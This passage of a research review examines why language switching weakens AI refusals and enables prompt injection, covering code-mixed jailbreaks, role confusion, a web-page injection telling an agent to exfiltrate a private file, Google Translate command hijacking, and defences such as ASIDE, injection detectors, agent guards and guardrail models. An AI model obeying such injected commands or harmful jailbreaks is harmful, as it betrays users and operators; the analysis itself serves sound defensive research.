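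*Minionese* suggests that the shared part of the mechanism is quite narrow. It trained classifiers to detect harmful requests in 18 languages and compared the directions they relied on. These were 40 to 65 degrees from the English ones even in well-resourced languages, and close to 90 degrees, or unrelated, in the lowest-resource languages. For comparison, a cosine of 0.90 corresponds to only 26 degrees. But a classifier's direction depends on which differences best help it detect harmful requests, and it can change more between languages than a difference in means.

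The benchmark also tested for several refusal directions at once. Only the main direction separated harmful from harmless requests in most languages, and even it barely separated them in the lowest-resource group.

### Safety neurons shared between languages

Researchers have also looked for shared safety behaviour in smaller parts of a model. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, define a *neuron* as one row or column of the weights that control how a model moves information between tokens. The word more often means a single number in an activation.

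They switched off one neuron at a time and measured how much the model's output changed. In each layer, they took the 3% of neurons with the largest effect on jailbreak prompts and excluded any that were also in the top 3% for ordinary prompts. The remaining neurons are a language's *safety neurons*, and those that also appear in the English list are its shared safety neurons.

The table shows how many percentage points the compliance rate rose when they switched off each group.

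| Model and test | All of a language's safety neurons | Only those shared with English |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3 8B, AdvBench-x** | 25.9 | 9.5 |
| **Qwen3 8B, MultiJail** | 32.6 | 11.9 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench-x** | 36.8 | 6.3 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B, MultiJail** | 36.0 | 5.7 |

Switching off the same number of random neurons never raised compliance by more than 3 points, so both groups contribute to refusals. The researchers describe the shared neurons as the backbone of safety in other languages. Switching off only these neurons had between about a sixth and two fifths of the effect of switching off all the safety neurons, which doesn't support the researchers' claim that the damage is comparable.

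The comparison is inexact, because only the averages for all safety neurons include English. There are also fewer shared neurons, so each may matter more. Even so, much of the safety behaviour seems to depend on neurons not shared with English.

*Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) also found that safety neurons overlap moderately between languages in models that process both images and text. These neurons transferred better between similar languages, which again suggests a partly shared mechanism.

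### Does mixing languages weaken the refusal signal?

Wang et al. and Ivanova both used single-language prompts, so their results can't show what happens when a request mixes two languages. If mixing itself weakens the refusal signal, a mixed request should score lower along the refusal direction than the same request in either language alone. No one appears to have made this comparison with ordinary mixed-language prompts. *Safety Targeted Embedding Exploit via Refinement* (2026) measures the direction on mixed-language prompts, but only ones designed as attacks.

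*Minionese* proposes that mixing languages interferes with how a model identifies the language of a prompt, whether or not the model represents the harm well. The evidence is indirect, because the benchmark's main measurements of harm and refusal signals come from fully translated prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, attacks that mixed English with Yoruba also succeeded less often (82%) than attacks in Yoruba alone (100%).

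In *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each word in a mixed-language prompt influences a model's answer. They mixed English with ten other languages and tested three small models. Mistral 7B's average rate of harmful answers rose from 18% for the original prompts to 72% for the mixed ones.

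When a prompt got a safe answer in English but a harmful one in its mixed-language version, the harmful words had much less influence in the mixed-language version. In one Hindi example, the influence of a word for damage fell from 0.92 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the model no longer detects the harmful intent.

The change in influence could instead result from the different answers. A refusal depends on the words that made the request objectionable, while an answer also depends on the details of what the user asked for. The comparison is also only with English, so any loss of influence could come from the other language rather than from mixing languages.

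Translating only the most toxic words produced far fewer harmful answers than mixing languages throughout the prompt. In Bengali, Mistral's rate of harmful answers was 64% for fully mixed prompts, but 28% with one toxic word translated and 18% with two. If the model answered mainly because it failed to recognise those words, translating them should have had a larger effect. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the surrounding words matter more because they help the model interpret the request. By contrast, Zhou and colleagues found that translating the harmful content weakened refusals more than translating the words that ask for it.

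## Why would a change of language turn text into a command?

No single explanation accounts for all the results on embedded instructions. The explanation with the most direct evidence is that models judge the source of text by how it reads and where it appears, with little regard for its role label. That explains why embedded instructions work at all, but not why their language would matter. Three other possible explanations concern language more directly. Models may follow English requests more readily because so much of their training is in English. They may treat text already in the output language as exempt from translation. Or they may treat a change of language as a sign that the text is addressed to them.

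### How models tell who is speaking

Ye and colleagues trained role probes that give the probability that the model represents a token as system, user, tool, reasoning or assistant text. They call the user probability *Userness* and the tool probability *Toolness*.

To find out how much the labels matter, the researchers removed them all from the gardening conversation. The probes still gave the model's reasoning an average 83% probability of being reasoning, compared with 85% when it was correctly labelled, even though they had learned only from labels. When the researchers labelled the whole conversation as a user message, the figure was again 85%, and the reasoning had a Userness of only 2%.

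They then took 200 real conversations and labelled the users' messages as tool output, which is where an agent usually meets an injected command.

| Model | Userness with the user label | Userness with the tool label | Toolness with the tool label |
|---|---|---|---|
| **gpt-oss-20b** | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| **gpt-oss-120b** | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| **Nemotron-3-Nano** | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
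| **Qwen3-30B-A3B** | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Toolness would be close to 100% in the last column if labels decided the role. Ye and colleagues call this failure *role confusion*, in which the model internally represents text that reads like a user's message much as it represents a real one, wherever the text came from.

Role confusion also predicts whether an injection succeeds. In 1,000 trials, an agent running on gpt-oss-20b had to summarise a web page that contained an instruction to send a private file to an outside server. The command's wording stayed the same, but the text around it suggested different sources. The agent obeyed 2% of the time when the command's Userness was lowest and 70% when it was highest. Userness still predicted obedience after controlling for the source named in the surrounding text.

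However, they changed Userness only through that surrounding text, which might have made the command more persuasive for some other reason. Changing the activations themselves, as researchers have done with refusal directions, would be a stronger test.

For the system role, position matters more than style. Ye and colleagues removed the labels from another set of conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly labelled system prompt 100 tokens in. The first tokens of the input scored close to 100% for the system role whatever they contained, while the real system prompt scored about 5%. They ran this test only on gpt-oss-20b.

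None of these experiments varied the language, and the web text used for the probes is mostly English. They still suggest that translating a command could change its apparent role, because very small cues can affect it. In gpt-oss-20b, the word "The" with no space before it raises the reasoning score, since that form occurs at the very start of the model's reasoning, but the same word in the middle of a sentence does not. Translation replaces all such cues at once. Whether the translated command looks more or less like a user's message would depend on the user messages the model saw in that language during training.

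Ye and colleagues also argue that models resist injections mostly by recognising familiar attacks, not by tracking where text comes from. If they are right, translating an attack should often make it more effective, because translation removes the familiar wording. In the email experiments with Gemini, translation mostly weakened attacks, although it strengthened some weak ones, as we would expect if Gemini had recognised them in English. But that version of Gemini had no added defences, so it may not have recognised many attacks in the first place.

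### Role signals in English and Chinese

No published study appears to have applied role probes to a change of language. In the closest work, *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to detect whether an agent's latest tool output contained an injected instruction, regardless of whether the agent obeyed it.

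The probes were evaluated by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen case with an injection higher than a randomly chosen case without one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The best probe for each of eight open-weight models had an AUC between 0.934 and 0.979 on attacks, tasks and system prompts that were not in its training data.

For one model, Qwen3 8B, they also built a Chinese version of the test environment.

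| Probe trained on | Tested on English | Tested on Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| **English** | 0.975 | 0.940 |
| **Chinese** | 0.953 | 0.976 |

The sign of an injection is therefore largely shared between the two languages, much like the grammatical and conceptual features that other researchers have found in the middle layers. But in the Chinese version, both the user's request and the tool output were translated. The test never put a Chinese instruction inside an English task, or the reverse, so the result can't show what a language switch does.

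Dong and colleagues also found that models obey injections even when this signal is strong. When an attacking model kept rewriting an injection until Qwen3 8B obeyed it, the probe still detected the injection almost every time (AUC 0.999). The signal was already present in the base model, before instruction tuning.

This seems to conflict with role confusion, which attributes the failure to how the model represents the source of the text. Both findings could be right, because the probes measure different things. The activations for a command's tokens could resemble those for a user's message, while the activation just before the model replies still reflects that something in the tool output looks wrong. In some models the signal fits a direct description, such as "prompt-injection risk is present", and in others it fits narrower cues, such as a tool result that seems to contain malicious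 instructions. A harmless request to answer a question might not produce the narrower signal at all.

### Shortcuts learned in training

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, examined how models come to rely on the wrong cues. They first tested whether training against prompt injection makes a model more sensitive to roles. They gave GPT-3.5 system prompts with instructions to refuse certain requests, and added a sentence cancelling the restriction. A model that distinguished between roles would follow that sentence in the system prompt but ignore it in a user's message.

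| Model | Refusals with the sentence in the user's message | Refusals with the sentence in the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5 before the training** | 100% | 74% |
| **GPT-3.5 after the training** | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The trained model refused almost every time, no matter who had lifted the restriction, apparently because it had learned to react to the sentence and not to its source.

To study this without attack wording in the training data, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 harmless examples. In each, the system prompt set a task, and the user's text could be read either as material for that task or as a request. For example, one system prompt asked whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical. The user's text was "What if humans could live forever?", and the right response was "Hypothetical".

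The fine-tuned model resisted many attacks that were not in its training data, but it had learned two shortcuts. One was to identify instructions by the type of task. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system prompt and the user's message, the output stayed largely the same, so the model was following whichever text resembled the tasks given as instructions in training. After they added swapped examples to the training data, the share of hijacking attempts that the model resisted rose from 33% to 72%.

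The other shortcut was closeness to the start of the prompt. In one test, the model had to follow a system prompt instruction to check for a password and ignore user text designed to make it print an unrelated word. It did this perfectly until the researchers put a few general sentences, such as a reminder that it was an AI assistant, before the real instruction. Its success rate then fell below 50%. Inserting blank tokens or changing only the numbers that mark each token's position had a similar effect. The model seemed to give special status to the first few tokens and treat everything after them alike.

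Wang and colleagues suggest that such shortcuts form because the markers between roles are a weak signal. Models see few of these markers in pretraining, so they rely on an easier cue whenever it predicts the role equally well. The researchers expect many more shortcuts to exist than the two they found.

A model could easily use language as a cue for which text is an instruction, although no one appears to have tested this. Suppose that most translation examples in a model's training give the instruction in English. When the task is to translate Chinese into English, any English in the prompt is then an instruction, and the model could learn to treat it as one. When the task is to translate English into Chinese, the instruction and the text to translate are both in English, so language doesn't distinguish them. A model trained this way would obey an added English line when translating into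 English but not when translating out of it, and it would translate a French or German line normally. The February tests on Google Translate found this pattern. The explanation is still a guess, because Google has not published the training data.

### When the system and the user disagree

A model may detect a conflict between instructions from two sources and still follow the wrong one. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of contradictory instructions, such as a system prompt asking for at least ten sentences and a user asking for fewer than five. Other versions put both instructions in the user's message and attributed them to sources of different standing, such as a chief executive and an intern, or a majority and a minority of professionals.

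Zeng trained probes on the last token of the prompt to predict which instruction the model would follow. They worked well for every kind of conflict between instructions, with an AUC above 0.89, and most of the information was present by about layer 10. The direction that predicted obedience to the system prompt was unrelated to the directions for the social versions of the conflict, so Llama doesn't seem to represent the system role as just another form of authority.

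Zeng also estimated how much each instruction, through the model's attention, raised or lowered the score of the first word of the answer. If *A* is the effect of the instruction that should win and *B* the effect of the other:

share of A = A ÷ (A + B)

If *A* is −1 and *B* is 5, the shares are −25% and 125%. Zeng treats opposite signs as evidence that the model has detected the conflict.

| | System against user | Majority against minority |
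|---|---|---|
| **Shares with opposite signs** | 25.6% | 16.4% |
| **Higher-ranking instruction has the positive share in those cases** | 10.9% | 71.7% |

The paper describes these figures as percentages of all prompts, but 71.7% can't be, so the second row presumably covers only the cases in the first. The measure is also flawed because effects of 1 and −5 give the same shares as −1 and 5, even though both effects have reversed sign. The contrast between the columns is large enough to take seriously, but the exact percentages are not reliable.

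On this evidence, a phrase such as "over 90% of professionals" influences Llama more than the system label does. Language is also a property of the text, so it too might outweigh a label. Zeng's data can't show whether it does. One of the five kinds of conflict was over the language of the answer, but the main results combine all five.

### Do English requests pull harder?

Sun and Miceli-Barone proposed that questions distract a model more in the language it knows best. Instruction tuning could explain this. If most of the tuning examples are in English, an English request should be the strongest cue to respond. The size of the imbalance is unknown because most developers don't publish the mix of languages they train on, and Sun and Miceli-Barone say only that English is likely to dominate.

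Their own results suggest that other languages exert this pull too. When they gave Llama 2 no example translation, larger versions were more likely than smaller ones to answer German, French, Romanian and Russian questions instead of translating them into English. Larger models usually know these languages better, so the pull may grow with a model's command of any language. It also disappears easily, since larger models mostly did better than smaller ones when the prompt included a single example translation.

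Shared representations would limit any advantage for English. If a Japanese request activates most of the same features as its English translation, much of what a model learned from English requests should carry over to Japanese. English would then have a small advantage over languages the model has learned well and a larger one over the others. This matches most of the results of Moon and colleagues, in which English was usually the hardest language to override, but often by less than two points.

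Some models don't follow English instructions best even without competing instructions, as Mason found with Mistral Medium 3.1. GPT-OSS-20B is the clearest case of English strongly affecting a model, since it overrated far more passages when the instruction was in English.

### Text that needs no translation

The usual convention in translation is to copy a sentence unchanged if it is already in the target language, and Miceli-Barone and Sun built this into their scoring. Some of their attacks included such a sentence, and their reference answers repeat it unchanged. Google Translate also returned the English line unchanged for several people who tried the trick in February.

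A line therefore doesn't become a command just because it is exempt from translation. If it did, those people would have got answers too. When the trick worked, the line disappeared from the output, so the model had neither translated nor copied it. Some second step must lead the model to treat the exempt text as an instruction.

A few of the answers hint at what that step is. The added line contained the phrase "your translation", and several answers began "In my translation", including one to a commenter on *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model behaviors behind task-specific fine-tuning* who had asked in Chinese whether the system was an Arhat, a Buddhist who has reached enlightenment. Copying the line would have left "your" unchanged, but someone replying to it would change "your" to "my". So the model apparently replied to the line, which fits role confusion better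 than a failure to translate.

The exemption has had little testing outside Google Translate. In both translation studies by Sun and Miceli-Barone, the command was always in the source language or in English, and never in the output language. (English was the source language in most of the pairs in the larger study.)

### Switching as a signal between people

Among bilingual speakers, a change of language can itself show who is talking and to whom. The linguist John Gumperz described how this works in *Discourse Strategies* (1982), using recorded conversations in three pairs of languages, including Hindi and English. He listed several functions of switching, two of which are relevant here.

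The first is quotation. Speakers often change language to report someone else's words, so the switch works like a pair of quotation marks. The quoted person need not have used that language. The second is picking out an addressee. In one of his examples, Hindi-speaking students are talking in English. One of them has just answered the door, and a friend asks in Hindi who it was. The switch shows that the question is for that student, not the whole group.

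Gumperz also found that the direction of a switch affects how listeners interpret a command. When a parent gave a child an order in one language and repeated it in another, listeners heard a switch into the family's own language as a personal appeal and a switch out of it as more of a warning.

Gumperz's account applies to language models only by analogy. He was describing people who share a community and its habits, and when software joins an English line to a Chinese question, the switch doesn't come from such habits. A model could in principle have learned the pattern from novels, chat logs or subtitles that contain switches, but no one has shown that any model has.

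The analogy also supports two opposite predictions. If a switch marks an addressee, a line in a new language should look like a remark addressed to the model, and the model should obey it more often. If a switch marks a quotation, the model should obey the line less often, because it should look like someone else's words, which a translator ought to report and not act on.

To explain the system prompt results, Mason proposed that commands carry different force in different languages. The idea draws on the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle, who distinguished the content of an utterance from the act a speaker performs by saying it. "Never use this tool" and "This tool is disabled" give a coding agent much the same information, but only the first is an order. Mason also rewrote three parts of the Spanish system prompt as statements of fact and tested it on Claude Haiku 4.5. Before the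 change, removing pairs of instructions raised the model's average score very slightly, by 0.010. Afterwards, removing them lowered it by 0.055, so the instructions had stopped interfering with each other. This shows that phrasing matters in Spanish, but not that commands have a different force in Spanish, because Mason did not rewrite the same parts of the English prompt.

### What each explanation predicts

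The table shows when each explanation predicts that a translation model will obey an added command more often. A "third language" is neither the source nor the output language.

| Explanation | Command in the source language | Command in the output language | Command in a third language |
|---|---|---|---|
| **It reads like a user's message** | depends on wording | depends on wording | depends on wording |
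| **Its task type or position marks it as an instruction** | no effect of language | no effect of language | no effect of language |
| **English pulls harder** | more if English | more if English | more if English |
| **English has become a shortcut for "instruction"** | no increase | more if English | more if English |
| **Text in the output language is exempt from translation** | no increase | more | no increase |
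| **A switch marks a new addressee** | no increase | more | more |

In Google Translate, the English line worked when English was the output language and failed when it was the source. French and German lines, which were in a third language at least some of the time, also failed. The English shortcut and the exemption both predict this pattern. A general pull of English doesn't explain why the English line failed when English was the source, and the addressee explanation doesn't account for the failures in a third language. The tests were too informal to settle which explanation is right.

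In the first translation study, which covers the source column, the added command lowered scores about as much in other source languages as in English, so an English command in the source language had no extra effect.

The best evidence for the third column comes from comparing English attacks with Czech and Japanese ones. General-purpose models answered the question less often when the attack was in English, which counts against both explanations that favour English. Language models fine-tuned for translation answered it more often when the attack was in English. The fine-tuning may have taught them to treat English as the language of instructions, which would explain the difference. But in the English attacks the question was in English too, so the command was not the only part whose language changed.

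Results from other tasks also count against the idea that switching languages makes a model more likely to follow a command. Nearly all the models that Moon and colleagues tested were better at ignoring a lower-ranking instruction when it was in a different language from the higher-ranking one. Planted English instructions worked about as well in non-English documents as in English ones. In the peer review experiment, the most effective hidden line was in the same language as the surrounding text.

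The addressee explanation therefore has the least support. English does have a stronger pull in some models, but the effect is small in most. The exemption and the English shortcut fit Google Translate, but neither has been properly tested elsewhere. Role confusion is compatible with all of these explanations, because it describes what happens once a cue has worked and leaves open whether language is such a cue. It could also combine with the exemption. A line in the output language might escape translation, and the model might then answer it only if its wording sounds like a user talking to a translator. That would explain why some paraphrases of the line failed when the tester tried them.

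### Why refusals may fail for a different reason

A jailbreak can succeed without role confusion, because the model is usually right to treat the harmful text as the user's request. Its mistake is failing to refuse, which can happen even when the whole prompt is in Yoruba, with no language switch and no text to translate.

The two failures also tend to vary with language in opposite ways. Models often refuse least in low-resource languages, but embedded instructions work less well in Swahili or Irish than in English. If an unfamiliar language simply made models more likely to treat text as a command, embedded instructions in those languages would work better than English ones.

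The failures could still share an underlying cause, since instruction following and refusal may both weaken outside English. This would explain the results on harmful requests only if refusal weakened more than the tendency to answer. The weaker signal along the refusal direction in those languages could have that effect.

Another possibility is that a model's helpful assistant character is weaker in some languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) compared Qwen3 32B's average activations when it answered normally with its average activations when it played another character. The difference between the two averages gives an *assistant direction*, which the paper computed separately in 31 languages.

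The cosine similarity between the English direction and the directions for other languages ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Two independent English runs had a similarity of 0.969 and two Swahili runs 0.886, so noise explains only part of the gap. In languages with less text online, the model's normal state was also closer to the role-playing end, so a request to play a harmful character would not have to move it as far.

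The researchers tested this with a published jailbreak, translated into nine languages, that asks the model to play such a character. Without intervention, the model gave clear and useful help with 51% of the harmful requests. Pushing its activations towards the assistant end cut this to 23%, and pushing them the other way raised it to 58%. The assistant direction therefore affects refusals, at least for this kind of jailbreak.

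The differences between languages mattered much less. Pushing the model away from the assistant end along a language's own direction raised harmful answers by only 2.1 percentage points more than pushing it along the English direction. A direction that differs from the English one is also not in itself a sign of weak safeguards. The Chinese direction had a cosine of only 0.62 with the English one, the lowest of any high-resource language, even though Qwen's developer is Chinese and the model's normal state in Chinese lay close to the English assistant end.

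## What reduces these effects, and at what cost?

Some protections make a model less likely to obey an embedded instruction, and others make it refuse harmful requests more consistently across languages. Researchers have tested few of them on input that mixes languages, so much of the evidence for them comes from tests in one language at a time.

| Protection | Aimed at | Tests involving a language switch |
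|---|---|---|
| **Fine-tuning for one task** | embedded instructions | English attacks on Czech and Japanese translation |
| **Separate embeddings for instructions and data** | embedded instructions | no known test |
| **Injection detectors and agent guards** | embedded instructions | a translated request with everything else in English |
| **Safety training in more languages** | lost refusals | no known test |
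| **English safeguards applied at run time** | lost refusals | no known test |
| **Guardrail models** | lost refusals | several tests, all on harmful prompts |

### Fine-tuning for one task

When a model is fine-tuned only to translate, every training example pairs a text with its translation. The translations include any questions and commands in the text, so the training never rewards answering them. This is probably why language models fine-tuned for translation answered fewer embedded questions than general-purpose models in the 2024 competition.

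Fine-tuning gives incomplete protection because it starts from a model that can already do many other things, and an unusual input may bring those abilities back. Switching languages may do this, since the fine-tuned models answered more often when an attack on Czech or Japanese translation was in English.

Specialisation also has drawbacks. A model that treats everything as text to translate can't follow a user's instructions about tone or audience, and a company needs a separate model for each task.

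### Marking instructions and data separately

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, cite earlier tests in which neither fine-tuning nor careful prompt wording reliably separated instructions from data. They changed the model's architecture instead. Before the first layer, a model looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its *embedding*. Normally the word "translate" gets the same embedding in a developer's instruction and in a pasted document, but ASIDE gives it a different one in the document.

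The software that assembles the prompt labels each stretch of text as instruction or data. Instruction tokens keep their usual embeddings. For data tokens, ASIDE splits the list into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees:

(x₁, x₂) becomes (−x₂, x₁)

Rotating each pair of entries by 90 degrees turns the embedding (3, 1, 2, 5) into (−1, 3, −5, 2). The result is at right angles to the original, because multiplying the two entry by entry and adding the products gives −3 + 3 − 10 + 10 = 0. The rotation loses no information, since turning each pair back recovers the original, and it adds no parameters to train. An attacker can't avoid the rotation by writing a fake role marker inside a document, because the software rotates everything in the document.

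The model still has to learn what the rotation means. Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six models on about 51,800 ordinary instruction examples, none of them attacks. For comparison, they trained the same models without the rotation, using markers and a written explanation to identify each part of the input.

Separation was measured by adding an unrelated instruction to either the instruction part of a prompt or the data. A model scores well if it follows the added instruction when it is in the instruction part and ignores it when it is in the data. The table lists four of the models, along with how often each followed instructions in the same test set.

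| Model | Separation, ordinary | Separation, ASIDE | Instructions followed, ordinary | Instructions followed, ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 2 7B** | 68.7% | 81.0% | 38.8% | 39.1% |
| **Llama 2 13B** | 67.3% | 80.9% | 60.3% | 61.9% |
| **Qwen2.5 7B** | 41.8% | 64.1% | 71.7% | 72.6% |
| **Qwen3 8B** | 45.3% | 71.4% | 58.9% | 66.3% |

Mistral 7B had the largest gain in separation, 44.1 points, but the share of instructions it followed fell from 45.0% to 25.3%. The researchers attribute this drop to a brittle measure, since Mistral did slightly better on a separate test of answer quality. They call the changes in the other models minor, although Llama 3.1 8B also fell, from 70.3% to 63.0%.

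ASIDE also reduced successful injections. On one set of attacks hidden in emails, web pages and other text, the average success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. On another it fell from 45.6% to 28.1%, but Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B hardly improved. Much of the protection seems to come from the rotation itself. When Zverev and colleagues gave the injected tokens in an ASIDE model their ordinary embeddings, the model followed the injected instructions almost twice as often.

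None of these experiments used mixed-language input. There is good reason to expect ASIDE to help, because the software assigns the label regardless of the text's language. A translation service could label everything the user pastes as data, including an English line under a Chinese question. The model would also have less need for shortcuts such as closeness to the start of the prompt. But ASIDE models learn from English examples to ignore commands in rotated text, and no one has shown that they also do this in Japanese or Hindi. The method also doesn't suit a general chatbot, where one message often contains both a request and the text to work on.

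### Detectors for injected instructions

A detector can screen a document for injections before the model reads it. Muhtadi and Tazwar (*MIPIAD*, 2026) trained one on English and Bangla. It averages the outputs of a small language model and a simpler classifier based on short sequences of characters. They built the training and test texts by inserting attacks into emails, tables, articles and code, and machine-translated the English material into Bangla. The test used kinds of attack absent from training.

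The detector caught 89% of the attacks (its recall), and 95% of the texts it flagged did contain one (its precision). The usual summary of the two is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The combined detector scores 0.92, but a rival that flagged every text scored 0.83. Because the rival flagged everything, its precision equals the share of test texts that contained attacks, about 71%. (The paper gives a ratio of about ten attacks to one harmless text, but its scores imply five to two.) In 1,000 texts with this mix, the combined detector would catch about 637 of 714 attacks and wrongly flag about 33 of 286 harmless texts, or 11%. If only one document in 100 contained an attack, more than nine in ten of its warnings would be false.

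False alarms did little damage in the experiment, because a flag only added a security notice to the prompt. Across seven models, average performance on harmless tasks stayed at about 53%. The success rate of attacks fell from 31.1% to 21.2% in English and from 26.0% to 20.2% in Bangla, so the benefit was larger in English. It fell most for Qwen3.5-9B, but the share of attacked tasks in which that model both ignored the injection and finished the job also fell, from 19% to 2%, which the averages don't show.

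Each text in the study was in a single language. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* is closer to a test of switching. It covers 19 guards, models that check each action an agent is about to take and block it if it looks unsafe. The researchers translated only the user's request and left the agent's reasoning, the tool output and the proposed action unchanged. The table shows the effect on five guards, in percentage points.

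| Guard | Harmless steps blocked, German | Harmless steps blocked, Amharic | Attacks caught, German | Attacks caught, Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nemotron 3.5 30B** | +4.7 | +5.0 | 0.0 | +1.7 |
| **Gemma 4 26B** | +0.6 | +3.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **Nemotron Nano 9B** | −0.7 | −1.4 | −3.1 | −7.4 |
| **ShieldAgent 7B** | −7.6 | −3.8 | −0.9 | +1.7 |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

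Mid-sized guards tended to block more harmless steps, and only guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters caught significantly fewer attacks. Rewording the request in English had less effect than translating it. Frontier models' verdicts barely changed, but in Gemini's case this was because it didn't use the request. It gave the same verdicts when the researchers withheld the request.

No version was entirely in Amharic, so the cause could be either the mismatch between languages or the guards' weaker performance in Amharic. The extra changes in verdict fell mostly on steps where the agent's own reasoning restated the request in English, which is some evidence for the mismatch. An agent that received a real Amharic request might reason partly in Amharic, so the problem could be smaller in practice.

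### Safety training in more languages

When a model stops refusing harmful requests because the language changes, the most direct remedy is to train it to refuse in more languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* describes a way to produce the training data at scale. A language model replaces the harmful phrases in an English prompt with labelled blanks, translates the rest, and fills the blanks in the new language. Filling them with harmless phrases instead produces nearly identical requests that a model should answer, and training on these discourages it from refusing everything that sounds dangerous.

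The researchers fine-tuned several models on data in 44 languages, then trained them further on pairs of better and worse answers. The table compares four chat models before and after both stages. The first two measures cover prompts in up to 60 languages, and the third is a test of school mathematics.

| Model | Compliance rate | Harmless requests refused | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0 → 68.5 |
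| **Olmo 3 7B** | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| **Apertus 8B** | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| **Apertus v1.5 8B** | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 80.2 → 72.4 |

All four models became safer but worse at mathematics. The researchers suspect that the general instruction data they mixed in caused the decline in mathematics, in which case better data might avoid much of it. The effect on refusals of harmless requests varied between models. Olmo went from refusing about one in 37 to one in five. Some of those refusals may be reasonable, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the labels that marked a request as harmless.

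Models improved nearly as much in languages absent from the training data as in those it included. At least some of this improvement probably carries over to prompts that mix those languages. But the main tests use fully translated prompts, so they can't show whether the training removes the extra risk that some models showed when speech mixed two languages other than English.

### Applying English safeguards at run time

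Developers can also use a model's English safeguards without retraining it, for example by translating each prompt into English and screening the translation. Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026), in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, report that this method can compete with multilingual detectors because English detectors are more mature. They also mention newer defences that make the safety decision in English but answer in the user's language.

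Translation adds a step to every request, and its errors affect the verdict. A mistake like the one that turned hot-wiring a car into warming it would make a harmful request look innocent. Dan and colleagues warn that translation is especially likely to change the meaning of dialect and mixed-language text, so this method may be least reliable for inputs that switch languages often.

The other method adds the English refusal direction to the model's activations. It needs no translation, but only someone who can change the activations can use it, and its effect depends on the language. Ivanova found that it worked much better in Belarusian than in Bashkir. Adding the direction to every prompt would cause unnecessary refusals, so a detector is needed to identify which prompts should get it, and the detector may be weaker outside English.

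### Guardrail models on mixed-language prompts

Guardrail models are the only protection against lost refusals that has published results on mixed-language prompts. An early comparison, *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity* (Yang, Roth and colleagues, 2024), tested four of them on the MultiJail prompts and the mixed-language versions from *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*. The scores are F1 multiplied by 100.

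| Guardrail model | English | Other languages | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aegis-Defensive** | 94.5 | 83.8 | 86.3 |
| **MD-Judge** | 92.3 | 37.1 | 49.6 |
| **Llama Guard 2** | 75.3 | 62.7 | 62.8 |
| **Llama Guard 3** | 80.2 | 76.7 | 75.3 |

Because every prompt in the test is labelled harmful, precision is always 100% and F1 depends only on the share of prompts a model flags. MD-Judge's F1 scores imply that it flagged about 86% of the English prompts and 33% of the mixed ones. The significant drop that Yang and colleagues attribute to code-switching appears only in comparison with English. Three of the four models did at least as well on mixed prompts as on prompts entirely in another language.

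Aegis-Defensive had the best score on mixed-language prompts, but in a separate test it wrongly flagged many harmless prompts in low-resource languages. Part of its success may come from flagging unfamiliar text as dangerous.

In *MrGuard*, Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025) trained a guardrail model to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict. They used English data and a smaller amount in Arabic, Spanish, Chinese and Russian, and gradually introduced slang and local references. They tested the model on MultiJail prompts that mixed English with one other language, which is closer to how people write than a mixture of ten languages. In another test, they placed each harmful prompt between harmless questions in Vietnamese.

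| Guardrail model | English | Average over unmixed languages | English mixed with another language | Between Vietnamese questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MrGuard** | 98.2 | 96.5 | 96.7 | 92.4 |
| **GuardReasoner** | 95.4 | 85.1 | 93.0 | 78.8 |
| **WildGuard** | 95.2 | 62.8 | 81.8 | 45.6 |
| **DuoGuard** | 90.6 | 51.9 | 71.2 | 0.6 |
| **Aegis 2.0** | 86.7 | 36.0 | 45.6 | 2.4 |
| **Llama Guard 3** | 80.7 | 77.1 | 77.1 | 8.7 |

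MrGuard scored only 1.5 points lower on mixed prompts than on English ones. Again, every model did at least as well on mixed prompts as it did on average on unmixed ones, so the English words may have helped.

The Vietnamese questions lowered scores far more. Llama Guard 3's score of 8.7 means it caught fewer than one harmful prompt in 20. The test did not include harmless questions in the same language as the harmful prompt, so the drop could come from the amount of harmless text rather than the change of language. MrGuard was less robust on a second set of prompts, where the added questions lowered its score from 93.5 to 81.1.

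These results don't measure the main drawback, which is how often MrGuard would block a harmless question that mixes Hindi and English. All the prompts count as harmful, so a guardrail model that blocked every mixed-language message would get a perfect score. MrGuard also has to write an explanation for each prompt, which takes more computation than a one-word verdict.

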